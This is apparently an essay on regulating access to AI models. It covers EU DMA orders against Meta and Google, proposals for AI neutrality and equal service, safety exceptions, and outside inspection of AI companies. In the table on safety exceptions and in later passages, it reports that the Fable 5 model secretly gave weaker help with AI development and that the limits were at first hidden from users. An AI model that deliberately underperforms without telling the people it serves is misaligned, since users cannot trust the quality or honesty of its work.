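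Meta has said it will appeal. It complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay. The complaint has some merit. Free access made sense as a temporary measure because it restored what rivals had before, but a final decision could set a cost-based price like the one for Google's search data.

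Meta objected that chatbots strain its systems. The Commission rejected this, along with the arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. If chatbots do send too many messages, Meta could set the same message limit for every assistant, including its own.

### Equal terms for companies that buy models

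A company that builds on Claude or GPT has no comparable protection. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a rule modelled on net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider may not slow down or block websites that compete with it. Under this rule, a model provider could not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality between similar customers, and its own products would count as customers.

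A model provider may also favor companies it has invested in. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models in its assistant for lawyers. OpenAI therefore has a reason to serve Harvey better than other legal startups, and Ramzanali and Rajan found no law against doing so. They also describe how Anthropic restricted its customer's customer, xAI, which was using Claude through Cursor.

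In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) also propose banning model providers from using customers' data to copy their products. iPhone developers had the same worry about Apple, which denied using their private data. Wheeler chaired the American communications regulator when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, and it repealed them under a later chairman in 2017. A neutrality rule for AI could be just as short-lived if a regulator adopted it without Congress.

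The argument draws on the law of common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that have had to serve everyone on reasonable terms. Narechania and Sitaraman think the technology itself concentrates the AI market, which is the usual reason for imposing such duties. One objection is that the leading AI company keeps changing. By one investor's count, OpenAI had half of business spending on model APIs at the end of 2023, but by 2025 Anthropic had 40 percent and OpenAI 27 percent. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that there may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a few months of power after a big release. A startup that loses access in those months could lose its customers for good.

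Neutral Inference, a February 2026 proposal by Besanson and a colleague, Marcelo Celani, sets out three duties that a regulator would have to check. Providers would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as their own products, keep records of how an assistant chooses between its maker's services and other companies', and offer fair, non-discriminatory terms with a quick way to settle disputes. The records matter because an assistant that books restaurants could send everyone to its owner's booking service without users noticing. In April, Besanson added a fourth duty, transparency about who gets which tier of model.

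To test for equal quality, an auditor would send identical requests through a provider's own app and through its API, at the same time and from the same region. The auditor would compare the slowest responses, because these make a product feel unreliable. If 95 percent of requests finish within 10 seconds through the provider's own coding tool but within 12 seconds through the API, the gap is 20 percent. Besanson and Celani suggest looking into any gap above 15 percent that lasts for a week without a documented reason. Some gaps will have innocent causes, which can include the provider's app storing earlier answers or running closer to the model's computers, so the auditor has to decide which differences count.

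The duties would apply only to providers that customers depend on heavily, that compete with those customers, that make switching expensive and that measurably discriminate. Besanson judges that Google and OpenAI already meet all four conditions. But the fourth requires a measured gap in service, and the gaps he gives for both companies are only his model's predictions, so a regulator would have to run the audit before designating any provider. His estimate that discrimination costs $66 billion a year is also uncertain because it depends on an assumed loss per user.

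A rule requiring fair terms would also need to define which customers count as similar. Google justified Spotify's special rate by saying how much Android needed Spotify, and an AI provider could say the same about any customer it wanted to favour. Bulk discounts are reasonable, so the rule would have to allow them while stopping a provider from designing a discount that only its partners can get.

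No authority has adopted any of these rules. American courts rarely force a company to deal with a competitor, so the rule would need new legislation, and Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted some. The European Commission recently decided not to extend the DMA to generative AI services, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler.

### How a safety exception becomes a loophole

Equal access rules must still let a provider refuse criminals, stop abuse and keep an unusually capable model from people who would misuse it. Supporters of neutrality agree. Ramzanali and Rajan would let a provider refuse terrorists and slow down spammers, and Besanson exempts measures against abuse. Railways were once under a similar rule. They could refuse to carry explosives, but they couldn't refuse a passenger because he was travelling to work for a rival railway.

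The wording of the exception determines whether the rule has any effect. If a provider only has to state a safety reason, it can restrict almost anyone, because most powerful uses of AI carry some risk. A narrow exception could require the provider to publish its reason beforehand, apply the restriction to its own products and staff too, and give others with a legitimate need a way to qualify. The table applies both versions of the exception to decisions Anthropic has made.

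| Decision | If any stated safety reason is enough | If the three conditions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off Windsurf because OpenAI planned to buy it | Not allowed, since the main reason was commercial | Not allowed |
| Refusing companies under Chinese control | Allowed | Doubtful, because those companies can't qualify; a government sanctions list would be a firmer basis |
| Secretly giving weaker help with AI development in Fable 5 | Allowed | Not allowed, since users got no notice and Anthropic kept using its best model for the same work |
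| Limiting Mythos Preview to chosen partners | Allowed | Allowed if others with a similar need could apply |

Besanson's exception is somewhere in between. Authorities would presume that a restriction on a model is acceptable if the provider published its purpose, included everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and said what conditions would lead to a wider release. He found that Anthropic's Project Glasswing met these conditions in April 2026, because Anthropic had explained its purpose, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and promised a broader release once its safeguards were ready. That seems generous, because Anthropic had about a dozen partners at the time, and many smaller companies and volunteers who maintain important software had a comparable need. If so few partners are enough, a company could meet the inclusion condition by admitting a few famous rivals.

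The DMA's own exception is stricter on paper. It allows only "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect a device's integrity, and the gatekeeper has to justify them. An AI rule could also put the burden of proof on the gatekeeper. The Android decision shows that this isn't enough by itself, because the Commission still let Google write the certification criteria for its competitors. An outside body that writes and applies the criteria would protect competitors better, but regulators would first have to find one that understands AI security well enough.

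### Making companies publish their models

No regulator or legislature seems to have proposed requiring AI companies to release their models' weights. Some laws and policies favour open release, but the developer still decides whether to publish. For example, the EU AI Act excuses many open models from some paperwork, and the companies that signed the July 2026 open letter asked the US government for money and shared tools.

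American legislators have come closest to an openness rule for AI models by proposing a duty to disclose information. In March 2026 Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8094* (2026), which would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set rules for telling the public about the training data and algorithms behind large models. A summary of the training data may help a publisher find out whether a developer used its books, but it wouldn't let anyone run the model.

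On phones, the most far-reaching order of this kind makes Google offer Google Play's catalogue to rival stores, though each developer can opt out. The search-data decision goes further, because Google has to share something valuable that it collected itself. But the Commission didn't require Google to share its algorithms, partly to preserve its incentive to improve them. Forcing a developer to hand over a whole model would remove much more of its incentive to spend billions on the next one.

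The security objection is strongest against rules that force providers to publish model weights. A regulator can reverse an order to open an API if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall published weights. The usual reply is that open models are already a few months behind closed ones. That's a good argument against banning open models, but it also makes forcing providers to release closed ones less necessary, since customers who want to run their own model can already download a fairly good one.

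A more modest idea is to make developers support the models they release. Lee and colleagues found that the typical developer contributes no code to llama.cpp, which runs its models on ordinary computers. Volunteers, the project's core team and a few companies do the work. Chipmakers contribute much more than model developers do, and by 2026 Nvidia was making about half of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan support, which is meant to work on many makers' chips. Lee and colleagues propose requiring developers of large open models to supply tested code for at least one type of chip other than Nvidia's, along with scripts for converting the model to standard formats. They also propose public funding for the software's maintainers and an FTC inquiry into how far users depend on Hugging Face's formats.

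This would help users of AMD or Apple chips, and it would create no new security risk because the models are already public. But the duty would fall only on developers that publish their models, not on their closed competitors. A developer unsure whether to release a model would have one more reason not to. A small university team might decide against publishing, so the size threshold matters. Public funding would bring the same benefit without discouraging release.

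### Notice, reasons and outside inspection

Procedural duties let a provider decide whom to serve but regulate how it does so. A customer would get notice before losing access, a specific reason, and an appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. The provider would also have to disclose when it had deliberately weakened a service, and let outside researchers examine how its restrictions work. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, and Fable 5's users at first had none.

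Apple's experience suggests that such rules may have only modest effects. Its formal complaints system in Europe changed about one decision in ten. Giving reasons still helps developers who lose their appeals, because those who know which rule they broke can comply or go to court. Outsiders can see how rarely Apple reverses a removal only because it published the figures.

Providers can object that explanations help attackers. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding the limits on Fable 5, but it made them visible within days. A rule could require less than full detail. An AI provider could say that a safeguard changed an answer without revealing which words triggered it, just as a bank can tell a customer that it blocked a payment on suspicion of fraud without explaining how it detects fraud.

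Emergencies also need an exception, because a provider shouldn't have to give a week's notice to someone who is writing malware. Under the Android decision, Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of severe and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer criticises the Commission for not saying how strong that evidence must be. In an emergency, a model provider could cut off a customer first and explain within a few days, and an independent reviewer could restore access. This rule would have been little burden for Anthropic in the Windsurf case, which involved no emergency.

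Reporting works best when outsiders can read the reports, because rival developers are likely to notice a problem with an interface long before an official does. The Commission's draft decision would have made all of Google's progress reports on Android public, including monthly ones. Under the final decision, Google has to provide a public version of only the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Wolters Kluwer compares publishing every report to a fire alarm, which anyone can set off, and the final approach to a police patrol, which depends on a few officers being in the right place.

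Some AI companies have started allowing outside inspection without a law requiring it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

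These arrangements show that a company can let outsiders see sensitive systems without losing its secrets, which weakens one argument against compulsory researcher access. They are only a partial precedent, because the companies chose the inspectors and agreed the scope of their work, and the inspectors study risks from the models, not whether a rival coding tool gets slower service. An auditor for Neutral Inference would need to see which requests a provider serves first and why, including commercial records that companies have more reason to hide. A law could also guarantee access even when a company did not want to grant it.

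### Rules that pull the other way

Some officials are trying to open access to AI while others are restricting it. The US order of June 2026 cut off customers worldwide from two models within hours. An equal-terms rule would not have helped them, because the provider would still have had to obey the order. Only the ability to use another provider or their own copy of a model would have protected them.

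Identity checks are spreading because providers use them to find resellers and to decide which security workers may use less restricted models. These checks can be compatible with openness if the criteria are public and small applicants can meet them. This is hard in practice. The search-data decision's conditions on users, investment and yearly audits keep out companies that only want a copy of Europeans' searches, but they also keep out a two-person search engine. Extra checks are a greater burden for small companies than for large ones and may exclude them.

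While the DMA lets the Commission require platforms to admit outside products, the EU AI Act has since 2 August 2026 let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore order Google to let an assistant into Android and also order the model behind that assistant off the market. These powers don't contradict each other, since a shop that must stock any safe product can still be forbidden to sell unsafe ones. The difficulty is that different laws set the safety standard. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Europe's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep a device as closed to attack as possible, while the DMA requires Google to give outsiders deep access to it.

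The Commission says both laws apply and leaves Google to find a design that satisfies them. Google must publish its first version of the certification terms by 1 February 2027. If the terms are so strict that no rival assistant qualifies, Google can cite the cybersecurity law as its reason, and the Commission will have to decide how far to accept that justification.
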